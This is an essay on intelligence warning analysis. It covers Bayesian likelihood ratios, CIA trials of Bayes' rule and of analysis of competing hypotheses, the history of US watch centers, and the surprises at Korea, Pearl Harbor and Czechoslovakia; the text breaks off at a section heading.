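In warning analysis, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an indication is if the threat is real than if it is not. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 2 percent chance that a neighboring country is preparing an attack, then observes up to three independent indications, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

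| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One indication | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Two indications | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| Three indications | 64 to 49 | 57% |

Because attacks were rare, a single fairly good indication leaves an attack improbable, but three make it more likely than not. Three indications that are equally probable with or without an attack (a likelihood ratio of 1) would leave the probability at its initial 2 percent. An analyst who only counted ticks would treat both sets of three as identical.

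The same arithmetic applies when analysts don't see an action they were watching for. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of seeing it if an attack is coming and a 20 percent chance if not. Seeing it has a ratio of 4. Not seeing it has a ratio of 20 to 80, or one quarter, which lowers the probability of an attack from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. If their sources are poor and would catch only one such action in ten, the chances of seeing it fall to 8 and 2 percent. Seeing it still has a ratio of 4, but not seeing it lowers the probability only to 1.9 percent. How much analysts can infer from an absence therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection, which Ramsey and Boerner left out.

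### When the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

The rise to 57 percent depends on the three indications being independent. In a large exercise, an army may cancel leave, alert its units and increase its radio traffic together. Once an analyst knows about one of these, the others are to be expected under either explanation, so multiplying three full ratios exaggerates the evidence. Several reports from one source, or about one event, should likewise share a single ratio.

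Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) describes a subtler form of this problem. A large state threatens a small neighbor, then moves troops toward the border. The analyst's alternative to invasion covers two possibilities: the large state may apply extreme pressure without invading, or it may do nothing unusual. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of such troop movements is 90 percent before an invasion, 80 percent during a pressure campaign and 5 percent in ordinary times. The movements would then be strong evidence against ordinary times but would barely favor invasion over pressure.

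Early in the dispute, the analyst may see only a 10 percent chance of a pressure campaign if no invasion is coming. Troop movements then have a 12.5 percent chance of occurring without an invasion, and their likelihood ratio is about 7. By the height of the crisis, after weeks of threats and alerts, the analyst may see pressure as the only realistic alternative to invasion. If the analyst now puts the chance of a pressure campaign without an invasion at 95 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the same troop movements are almost no evidence of an invasion. Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognize this pattern, in which evidence looks ambiguous at the time and obvious afterward.

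Evidence can also become less reliable over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed these assurances could not treat them as permanent, because governments change their minds. Other evidence may influence an adversary's plans instead of reflecting them. President Kennedy warned publicly that summer and autumn against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. He presumably hoped to deter Moscow, which would lower the odds of a deployment. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically might raise the odds instead, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such a warning if missiles were coming.

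Unreliable reports are hard to use because analysts judge them by what they already believe. An analyst who doubts that Moscow would send missiles to Cuba will also doubt a refugee who claims to have seen one, so the report cannot change the analyst's mind. Zlotnick's practical answer in 1967 was to set aside whether such a report was true and consider only how much more often refugees would make such claims if missiles were coming than if they were not.

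### Trials at the CIA

The main argument for calculating overall odds from individual judgments came from experiments at the University of Michigan. Students read accounts of an imaginary international crisis, judged how much more probable each event would be if war were coming, and gave their own overall odds. When their individual judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically estimated about 2 to 1, and when those judgments implied 19 to 1 in favor of peace, they estimated about 6 to 1. Their overall estimates were less extreme than their own judgments of the evidence implied, especially when the evidence pointed to war.

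Zlotnick reports that the CIA tried Bayes' rule on the Cuban missile crisis, using the evidence available in 1962. The analysts started in January with odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba. They merged related reports into single items and discounted them for unreliability. One item included a remark by a Cuban, by one account Che Guevara, that in September Cuba would be "the buckle" in a belt of bases like the one NATO had around the Soviet Union. The analysts gave the item a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

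By mid-September the calculated odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, which agreed with the official estimate at the time that the Soviet Union would probably not send them. By the end of the first week of October the odds were even. An official who saw this might have noticed how fast the odds were changing about a week before photographs revealed the missiles.

The trial has two weaknesses. The analysts chose their ratios in 1967, when they already knew the outcome. Merging the reports also left few separate items, so the starting odds had a large influence. If the analysts had begun at 100 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would have brought them only to 10 to 1 against by early October.

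Testing a method during a live crisis avoids hindsight. In August 1969, after several intelligence officers had warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month, the CIA asked six senior analysts for their estimates. Their initial probabilities ranged from 20 to 85 percent, according to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972). Each week in September, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate. They also agreed on a list of relevant events and judged how probable each event was with and without a coming attack. Bayes' rule was then used to compute a second estimate for each analyst from these judgments.

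No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. The calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85 percent. This is weak evidence for the calculation method, because any procedure that lowered estimates would have looked good in a month without an attack.

Fisk was more confident that the method helped by recording how analysts judged the evidence. Before the experiment, the analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterward, the record showed, for example, that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another thought it a profound sign that there would be no war. Fisk compared the method to an accounting system because it let an official see where the analysts disagreed.

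The CIA later used the rule in regular reports on possible hostilities in Vietnam, along the Sino-Soviet border and in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) gives a typical calculation. An analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says the country's economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges the chance of such a statement to be 99 percent if an offensive is planned and 80 percent if it is not. The statement sounds ominous, but it raises the probability of an offensive to only 12 percent because a minister might easily make it even if none were planned.

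Schweitzer also describes practical difficulties. Each report took several days to produce, which was too slow for a crisis. Some analysts adjusted their numbers to get the result they wanted, but this almost stopped once the published charts no longer identified their individual calculations. An estimate of zero was dangerous because no later evidence could raise it.

The reports were popular with readers, and the calculations moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But Schweitzer acknowledged that the studies had only "successfully predicted non-events." None of the attacks they considered took place during the periods studied, so the studies could not show whether the method would have warned of one.

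### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many analysts dislike putting numbers on their judgments. "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses," a chapter in CIA veteran Richards Heuer's 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, offers a method that does not require them. Heuer's main concern was that analysts tend to choose the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they find some. They may never notice that the same evidence fits other explanations equally well.

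Heuer's procedure, usually called ACH, has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things that should have happened but have not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
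4. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that does not help distinguish them.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the conclusions depend on a few items that might be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future events that would show that the situation is taking a different course.

In the third step, analysts work across each row, considering one piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness. Analysts do not work down the columns until the fifth step, when they concentrate on inconsistent evidence because it is easy to compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the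 most likely, although Heuer calls this only a rough ranking and expects analysts to use their judgment.

Heuer also distinguishes a disproved hypothesis from one that lacks support. Analysts often dismiss deception because they have found no sign of it, but a competent deceiver would leave few. Heuer wants them to keep deception on their list of hypotheses until they have searched for evidence of it and found none.

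ACH addresses the problem of the five ticked entries by requiring analysts to compare each action with an exercise and a bluff as well as an attack. But it has no step for prior probabilities. If a realistic exercise and a disguised attack are both consistent with everything analysts have seen, the matrix shows a tie, even though exercises are far more common than attacks.

### What controlled tests found

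*Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential, and American and British government handbooks have taught his analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The method became popular long before there was experimental evidence about it. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews a few earlier studies with very small samples. In one, with 24 participants, ACH reduced bias toward an initial hypothesis only among people without analytic experience.

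Dhami and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization, and randomly assigned half of them to a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5 to 45 percent, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as independent, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent, and the largest tribe was second at 31 percent.

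| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more attentive to which evidence was useful, as Heuer intended, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. It also made them much less likely to use the base rates, which in this experiment were the population shares. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's instruction to rely on inconsistent evidence alone, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts practice it after a short course. With only 50 participants, it could not rule out a modest benefit.

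Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should have worked better on this tidy problem than on a real one. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the task supplied all four hypotheses and guaranteed that the captive had told the truth. It therefore could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of a neglected explanation or suspect deception, which may be the method's most valuable functions in warning.

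Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the analysts had assigned to the tribes and likewise found that ACH did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers applied two simple statistical corrections, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts.

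### Validating the indicators

In the last step of ACH, analysts choose indicators to watch for in the future. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the trained analysts proposed 68 indicators. Of these, 22 could have supported the analyst's conclusion and 19 could have contradicted it. The other 27, two-fifths of the total, were neutral and of doubtful use because they could have done either, depending on the circumstances.

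Heuer and Randolph Pherson had already proposed a way to check whether an indicator distinguishes one scenario from others in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts write several scenarios across the top of a matrix and the indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in the scenario it is supposed to reveal and in each of the others, a comparison that expresses the likelihood ratio in words. They keep indicators that are likely in the first and unlikely in the rest, and discard or rewrite those that would appear in almost any scenario.

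Tighter military security would probably fail the check because it has so many innocent causes. Analysts might replace it with a narrower indicator, such as the closure of railways near the border when no one has announced an exercise. Dhami and colleagues did not test validation itself, so their results show why analysts need such a check, but not that this one improves warning. The ratings are also opinions, like the weights that Ramsey and Boerner collected.

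Analysts who apply the check too strictly could discard some of their best entries. Suppose they have a 95 percent chance of seeing ammunition move forward before an attack and a 60 percent chance of seeing it during an exercise. Seeing it would multiply the odds of an attack relative to an exercise by only about 1.6, so analysts might drop the entry from the list. But not seeing it would cut those odds to one-eighth of what they were.

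## How watch centers turned reports into warnings

Methods for weighing evidence are of little use if nobody sees all the evidence, as happened before the Cuban missile crisis. American intelligence agencies tried to bring scattered evidence together at the National Indications Center in Washington. It was a watch center, an office staffed around the clock to screen reports for indications and alert analysts and officials. The center served the Watch Committee, a group of senior intelligence officers who normally met once a week to judge whether an attack might be coming.

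### A week at the National Indications Center

When Patton described the system in 1959, the Center had a staff of 25. Its intelligence officers were mostly colonels and naval captains from the major agencies, supported by administrative, communications and graphics staff. A duty officer was present day and night and kept in touch with duty officers elsewhere. The agencies sent the Center a routine flow of information, along with reports their own people had picked out as possible indications.

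Most agencies left this screening to their ordinary offices, but several also kept a small group that did nothing else, as a backup. The Air Force ran its own round-the-clock center, which was the hub for smaller ones in its regional commands. Each major joint military command outside the continental United States had a local version of the Watch Committee and sent its reports to Washington.

The Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired the Watch Committee, which answered to the United States Intelligence Board, a council of agency heads. A normal week ran as follows:

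| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Friday to Monday noon | The Center and the agencies screen incoming reports. |
| Monday afternoon | The Center's staff reviews the information and teletypes a preliminary agenda to the agencies. |
| Tuesday | Each agency holds a "pre-watch" meeting, with Center staff present, to select information for the committee. The Center prepares the final agenda and charts. |
| Wednesday morning | The committee reviews the evidence for two or three hours and drafts its conclusions at the table. |
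| Wednesday afternoon | Members check the conclusions with the Board. The Center sends the agreed version to officials and drafts a summary of the evidence. |
| Thursday | Board members and desk analysts comment on the summary. The Center revises it and submits it to the Board for approval. |
| Friday morning | The printed report goes out, and the cycle starts again. |

Patton admitted that the procedure was complex and sometimes ponderous, but he thought that arguing over minor issues every week had taught the participants to agree quickly on major ones. In a crisis the committee could meet daily, and its conclusion occasionally reached the White House less than an hour after the call to meet.

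Reports were often slow to arrive, and a quick meeting could not make up for the delay. Patton complained that, apart from a few highly select messages, information took unacceptably long to get from the field to the analysts who needed it.

The staff also needed a good record of old reports. Grabo points out that the night duty officer may know the latest news better than anyone but never have seen the earlier reports that would explain it. Patton's colleagues kept three card files, arranged by subject, by date and by the apparent direction of attack. They summarized developments on long paper charts, and the Air Force designed a display board for its centers. Some people suggested a machine that would store weighted reports and produce a "temperature" reading, with a predicted place and time of danger. Patton hesitated because the reports and the weights would be so uncertain, but he did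 not rule the idea out forever.

### Graded warnings and the search for more evidence

Patton wanted to warn officials as early as possible, which meant doing so before analysts were sure. He therefore described three grades of warning:

- A general warning might convey only the analysts' sense of unease.
- A conditional warning told officials that hostilities might be imminent if certain further actions took place.
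- An unconditional warning expressed the analysts' conviction that an attack was coming.

Analysts made the best use of an indicator list by issuing conditional warnings, which listed the events that would change their judgment. Officials could then decide in advance how to respond if those events occurred.

When analysts noticed a pattern of minor signs, they asked collectors in the field for information on the major indicators. When they saw a first major indication, they looked for the others expected with it. Suppose a source reported the delivery of nuclear weapons to a Soviet bomber unit. Collectors might check whether tanker aircraft had moved to forward bases and whether an unusual number of submarines had left port. If good sources found the tankers and submarines in their usual places, the delivery was more likely to be a drill. Patton thought either a pattern of minor signs or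 a single major indicator justified some form of warning, even if nobody was yet convinced that war was near.

He also proposed collection orders that would take effect only during an alert, when certain kinds of information would matter more. Agencies could plan some riskier reconnaissance missions in advance and hold them until their suspicions justified the risk.

The American military still grades its warnings. Proctor describes four Watch Conditions: 4 is an environment in which a crisis could develop, 3 is a potential crisis, 2 is a probable crisis, and 1 is an imminent crisis. Leaders have less time and fewer ways to prevent a threat as it becomes clearer, so they have the most freedom to act at Watch Condition 4, when they have the least evidence to justify acting.

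Grades are useful only if officials notice them. Grabo describes analysts burying warnings deep in long factual reports, where a busy official would probably never reach them. After a crisis, agencies sometimes collected these warnings to show how well they had performed. She also cautions against saying that an adversary can attack if it chooses to, because readers may take this as reassurance that it has not yet decided, when the evidence suggests that it probably has.

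### Specialists, alarmism and consensus

Patton favored a small group of officers who would consider information only from the point of view of warning. Their working assumptions would be that the Communist states were looking for a good moment to start a war, that the attack might come during a period of international calm, and that Soviet leaders might attack with weaker forces than Americans thought necessary. They would therefore treat every military exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal. Patton acknowledged that any of these assumptions could be wrong in a given case, and he did not want officers to be ruled by them.

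The alternative was to teach the whole workforce to think this way. Patton compared that to a highway safety campaign or a campaign against sin, and he feared it might make intelligence reporting in general alarmist. A few specialists could rely on regional and technical experts for detailed knowledge. In his experience, officers with this assignment became "enthusiasts, if not zealots."

Patton disputed the objection that zealots would raise too many false alarms. They could not issue a national warning on their own, he replied, because every conclusion had to survive joint discussion. He reported, without giving figures, that the system had reduced the number of alarms, particularly those that began outside intelligence circles when people interpreted events hastily.

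Joint discussion could also weaken a justified warning. Grabo, a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, found that bringing more people into a judgment often diluted it for the sake of unanimity. In the crises she had studied, the people closest to the truth were often a minority within every agency. The usual remedy, a footnote recording one agency's dissent, did not help them because they had not persuaded their own agencies either.

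Grabo may overrate these minorities, since people remember a lone dissenter who was right more readily than one who was wrong. But a procedure that requires many people to agree will probably stop some true alarms along with the false ones. CIA's *Strategic Warning* notes that analysts are blamed for failing to warn when they are too cautious and for "crying wolf" when they are too aggressive.

### Korea in 1950

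The Watch Committee began meeting every week after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and it faced a major test within months of its creation. On 3 October, Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing and told him that China would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. According to Euan Davis, such threats tended to be dismissed as a diplomatic ploy to restrain the United States and its allies.

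UN forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October. By the end of the first week of November, the Chinese had driven the American Eighth Army back to the Ch'ongch'on River and delayed the advance of X Corps farther east. They then withdrew behind a screen of North Korean soldiers. According to the U.S. Army's official history, this left the UN command uncertain about the purpose and extent of the intervention.

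The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), a national estimate of 8 November, put Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000. On 15 November, the Watch Committee warned of a large-scale intervention. Nine Chinese armies, a far larger force than the estimate gave, took part in the offensive that followed.

The next day, General MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo briefed Army officers in Washington. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen 1988) quotes their comparison with the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, in which "overpowering the enemy was only half of the battle." UN forces were preparing for a final push to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, which officials in both cities hoped would end the war. A later CIA study lists another estimate of Chinese intentions, dated 24 November. The main Chinese offensive began two days later, before anyone had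 ordered UN forces to halt or prepare defenses.

Grabo concedes that the committee's warning could have been clearer and more forceful, and that nobody can establish who read it or believed it. Other accounts focus more on MacArthur. CIA's *Two Strategic Intel Mistakes* describes his disregard for Chinese soldiers and his habit of choosing staff officers who shared his confidence in his judgment. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* adds that he wanted no outside intelligence service to challenge him. His intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, had assured him in June that North Korea would not invade.

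Grabo believes a single staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing MacArthur at the right time. But MacArthur might never have listened to such an officer, given how he chose his staff. The underestimate of Chinese strength also mattered, since a commander who thought he faced 40,000 Chinese troops had less reason to stop than one who knew the real number.

Grabo's rule is that a warning exists only once the policymaker knows of it, and Korea is her main example. Under this rule, analysts must repeat a warning until leaders recognize it, even if they issued a similar one the week before. But analysts cannot control how leaders respond. Proctor quotes a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Western intelligence services are not supposed to recommend policy, and Proctor notes that persuading a leader to act on a warning comes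 close to doing so.

### From the Watch Committee to a single officer

The Watch Committee lasted until 1975. By then it had failed to foresee the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, and critics had faulted its procedures for years. *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum, summarizes a 1974 CIA report that recommended narrowing the system's focus to the most direct threats, especially from the Soviet Union and China. The report also recommended that the staff work closer to the analysts and communications it depended on.

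A new Strategic Warning Staff, with positions for ten analysts, began work in the Pentagon on 3 March 1975 under a special assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence. The staff planned to invite contributions from the agencies and note their major disagreements, but it could publish its own interpretation. According to the memorandum, this would avoid "the least common denominator approach" of the old committee. When time was short, the special assistant could warn the president directly.

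The narrow focus soon caused problems. CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) explains that officials gradually realized that most warning failures had involved neither attacks on American forces nor any use of force by the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. Some colleagues described the specialists as "sitting around waiting for World War III." In October 1978 the agencies gained a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official accountable for warning about all kinds of foreign events.

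This officer had a staff of two and supervised the Strategic Warning Staff, which still concentrated on the Soviet Union and China. By January 1981, 24 of the 31 formal alerts issued since the officer's post was created had concerned other areas. The officer worked at CIA headquarters in Virginia while the Strategic Warning Staff remained in the Pentagon, so they worked together by telephone and shuttle bus. The memorandum proposed replacing the separate staff with six officers at CIA headquarters.

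A decade later, a DCI task force that had heard 47 expert witnesses found that the organizational problem remained. Its report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), called the national warning system "more of an illusion than a reality." The task force praised the work of the National Intelligence Officer for Warning but called the post a token approach, because the other agencies had never built strong programs around it. Their watch centers mostly reported current events. The task force also found that the agencies rewarded consensus and discouraged analysts from considering "unthinkable" interpretations of ambiguous evidence.

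The task force recommended promoting the warning officer and letting them add a separate assessment whenever the joint one was incomplete or misleading. It also wanted each major agency to have a small group of experienced warning analysts with direct access to senior managers. But in 2011 the Director of National Intelligence, who by then headed the American intelligence agencies, abolished the warning officer's post (Kimmelman, 2017, *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*). The Defense Department kept its own warning network.

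### A specialty or every analyst's duty

The CIA's analytic directorate had long held that "every analyst is a warning analyst," a phrase that Jack Davis's 2003 paper on strategic warning takes from the directorate's guidance. On this view, careful analysis is the best guarantee of good warning, and a separate profession is unnecessary. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, whose history of warning Proctor cites, believe the United States has used this system since it abolished the national warning post. They oppose it because they think few people have the right character for warning work. Grabo's list of desirable traits includes initiative, a willingness to risk being wrong and indifference to rewards.

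Proctor is not persuaded by the argument from character, since the same traits would help any analyst. He thinks warning differs from other analysis because it focuses on possibilities rather than probabilities, a habit of thought that training can develop. The DCI Task Force had similarly found that warning analysts used the same logic and sources as their colleagues but were more likely to identify threats because they deliberately looked for them. For the same reason, they may also be more likely to see threats that do not exist.

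Proctor doubts that ordinary offices would give analysts enough chance to think this way. Officials constantly ask for news, and managers may reward analysts for the number of reports they publish. Once an office has settled on an interpretation, the analysts who developed it struggle to challenge it. These pressures would also affect analysts who had to watch for covert AI programs alongside their other work.

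Separate warning offices need access to senior officials and the authority to ask other offices for help, and those offices may resent the intrusion. Proctor suggests that a small group of specialists could instead coordinate the work of regular analysts and press them to consider alarming explanations. This is a reasonable compromise because it leaves the analysis to those who know the subject best, but makes someone responsible for asking whether they have missed a threat.

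Proctor also discusses a proposal by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy for a small warning office in the White House, outside the intelligence agencies. Its location might help warnings reach the president, but Proctor finds it unclear how such an office would follow a threat after identifying it. He expects it to face most of the difficulties that earlier warning offices faced.

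## Surprise despite good evidence at Pearl Harbor and in Czechoslovakia

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. The United States had no watch center, and nobody was responsible for putting together all the evidence about Japan's plans. By August 1968, American intelligence agencies had watch centers, indicator lists and extensive coverage of the Soviet army, yet the invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised many of their analysts and the president.

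### What Americans knew before Pearl Harbor

The best American source was Magic, the cover name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Army and Navy codebreakers had solved Japan's main diplomatic cipher in 1940, but they could read very little of the main Japanese naval code. The table lists the signals that investigators and historians have discussed most.

| Signal in 1941 | Who had it | Why it did not alert Hawaii |
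|---|---|---|
| January: the American ambassador in Tokyo reports a rumor that Japan plans a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. | State Department, naval intelligence, Admiral Kimmel in Hawaii | Naval intelligence told Kimmel that it did not believe the rumor. |
| 24 September: Tokyo asks its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships are in each. | Magic readers in Washington | Some officers thought Tokyo wanted shorter reports or was planning sabotage. Nobody sent the message to Hawaii. |
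| November: Tokyo sets a deadline for its talks with the United States, then extends it to 29 November. | Magic readers in Washington | The messages named no target. |
| Late November: Japanese troop convoys move south. | Washington, Hawaii, the Philippines, the British | The convoys pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan did attack. |
| 1 December: the Japanese navy changes its radio call signs for the second time in a month, and analysts cannot locate its main carriers. | Navy radio analysts and Kimmel in Hawaii | During earlier silences the carriers had apparently stayed in home waters. |
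| Early December: Tokyo orders several embassies and consulates to destroy codes. | Washington, then Kimmel | Kimmel did not tell the Army commander in Hawaii. The order fitted a war that began anywhere. |
| 7 December: Tokyo tells its ambassador to deliver a final note at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. | Magic readers in Washington | The Army's warning went by commercial telegraph and arrived after the attack. |

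Secrecy was one reason nobody combined these signals. Only a small group in Washington saw Magic regularly. A courier usually waited while each official read the messages and then took them away, so the official could not compare them with later ones. The few intelligence officers who kept files spent much of their time translating and delivering new material.

The division between the services caused further trouble. Kimmel commanded the fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that were supposed to protect it in port. On 27 November both received warnings that war might be close. The Navy called its message a "war warning" but named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Short prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them more easily. He told Washington so, and nobody corrected him. Short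 mistakenly believed that the Navy was flying distant patrols, and naval officers mistakenly believed that the Army's radar was operating around the clock.

### Signals, noise and missing information

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She defined a signal as evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise as the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. In her view, the United States had enough relevant materials to anticipate the attack but was misled by "a plethora of irrelevant ones."

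For example, the request to divide Pearl Harbor into areas, which looks decisive in hindsight, arrived in the autumn of 1941 among Japanese requests for information about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Other reports suggested that Japan might attack the Soviet Union, which was then fighting for survival against Germany. Wohlstetter argued that people notice a signal more easily if they already have the right danger in mind, and few American officials expected an attack on Hawaii.

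David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected this account in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991). He pointed out that no decrypted message had mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. Japan did not tell its diplomats about the plan, the carriers kept radio silence, and the United States had no spy in the Japanese naval staff. Kahn concluded that the failure was in collecting information and that better analysis could not have made up for it.

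Grabo thinks real crises often produce too much information, which puts her closer to Wohlstetter than to Kahn, but she cites a fact that supports Kahn. On 5 November the Japanese navy issued a war plan that accurately detailed its coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia. The plan left out the mission against Pearl Harbor, which commanders passed on only by word of mouth. An American spy who stole the document would have had a genuine plan that made Hawaii look safer.

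Orders to destroy codes were far more probable if Japan was about to go to war than if it was not, and this high likelihood ratio made them strong evidence of war. They were about equally probable whether the war would begin in Manila or Honolulu, so they gave almost no information about the target. Most of the other signals had the same limitation. The United States therefore had good evidence that war was near but very little that Pearl Harbor would be attacked.

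The September request was the main exception. If one analyst had compared it with the missing carriers and the expired deadline, an attack on the fleet might still have seemed unlikely, but it would have been worth checking. Wohlstetter is persuasive on this point, as is Kahn in arguing that nobody could have predicted the raid with confidence from these fragments.

Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), also doubts that the problem was mainly noise. He argues that leaders usually act on specific information about a coming attack if they are receptive to it, but seldom on general warnings. He contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then, American codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese naval code to identify Midway as the target. Admiral Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, trusted them and positioned his carriers in time to surprise the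 Japanese.

The commanders in Hawaii could have obtained some of the missing information. In March 1941 the Army and Navy air commanders there wrote that the most likely and dangerous form of attack was an air raid launched from carriers, probably at dawn. They considered long-range patrols in every direction desirable but lacked the aircraft and crews to sustain them. Kimmel could still have searched some of the most dangerous sectors for a limited time, but he chose to save his patrol planes for training and for operations he expected once war began.

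The Japanese carriers launched their planes about 230 miles north of Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. Patrols to the north on the afternoon of 6 December might have found them, though nobody can know whether Kimmel would have picked the right sector or whether the weather would have allowed a sighting. Patton's idea of holding extra reconnaissance in reserve for an alert suits this situation well, because several days of extra flights would have made sense even if analysts were not convinced that a raid was coming.

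### Czechoslovakia from May to August 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became the leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party. He relaxed censorship and began political reforms, but promised to keep the country in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet leaders feared that the party would lose control and that the reforms would spread. The chronology below draws on Grabo and the CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, a collection of declassified documents with a historical overview.

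| Date | Soviet and allied actions | What American intelligence made of them |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 May | Soviet units move to the Czechoslovak border. One regiment reportedly receives its basic load of ammunition, which is then withdrawn. | The CIA counts 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention but thinks Moscow is putting pressure on Dubček. |
| 31 May–30 June | Warsaw Pact troops enter Czechoslovakia for an exercise called Šumava, which formally runs from 20 to 30 June. Soviet troops stay on afterward. | Analysts see the troops but probably underestimate their number. |
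| 23 July | Moscow announces a large supply exercise, calls up reservists and takes trucks from the civilian economy. | Analysts consider this the most ominous of the summer's exercises. |
| 26–31 July | East German divisions move into restricted areas, Soviet divisions in Hungary leave their bases, and more Soviet troops enter Poland. | The CIA reports many of these movements within days. |
| 29 July–3 August | Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders hold talks and then meet other allies. The last troops from the June exercise leave Czechoslovakia. | Officials in Washington become less worried. CIA military analysts report that preparations for an intervention are complete. |
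| 7–9 August | Most Soviet leaders leave for vacations near the Black Sea, and the Soviet press has stopped attacking Czechoslovakia. | Analysts infer that Dubček has more time. |
| 10–20 August | The supply exercise ends. The Warsaw Pact announces the start of a communications exercise, and Soviet forces hold an air-defense exercise. | The forces remain in place, but the CIA has no current satellite photographs. |
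| 18–19 August | Soviet leaders return early for an emergency meeting, and military radio traffic in central Europe goes silent. | News of the meeting reaches the director of the CIA on 20 August. |
| 20–21 August | Soviet airborne troops seize Prague's airport at about 11 p.m., and some 20 divisions cross the borders. | NATO radar operators find their screens over Prague blanked out. |

### Exercises as cover

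The Soviet Union could not hide the movement of so many troops, so it called their activities exercises. Western intelligence had long expected this pretext, but it still worked, partly because large exercises were common and because the June exercise gave Soviet troops a reason to be inside Czechoslovakia. Grabo says the so-called exercises in July and August were solely preparation for the invasion.

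The supply exercise was the best chance to see through the cover. In peacetime most Soviet armies lacked the transport and supply units needed for a long fight. According to a CIA memorandum from early August, printed in the CIA collection, divisions could travel far without this support but could fight for only a few days. Analysts had therefore treated the movements of May and June mainly as a show of force. In late July the Soviet Union began filling the gap with reservists and civilian vehicles, on a scale the memorandum described as unprecedented in peacetime.

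The Soviet Union requisitioned trucks and drivers during the harvest, when farms badly needed them. Grabo regards these preparations as perhaps the most decisive evidence. A government that only wanted to frighten Dubček could have moved tanks to the border without supplying them for an invasion. Her argument is strong, but she overstates it when she says there was no other conceivable need. A government might also prepare realistically to make its threat more believable, or to act quickly if talks failed.

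### What analysts missed

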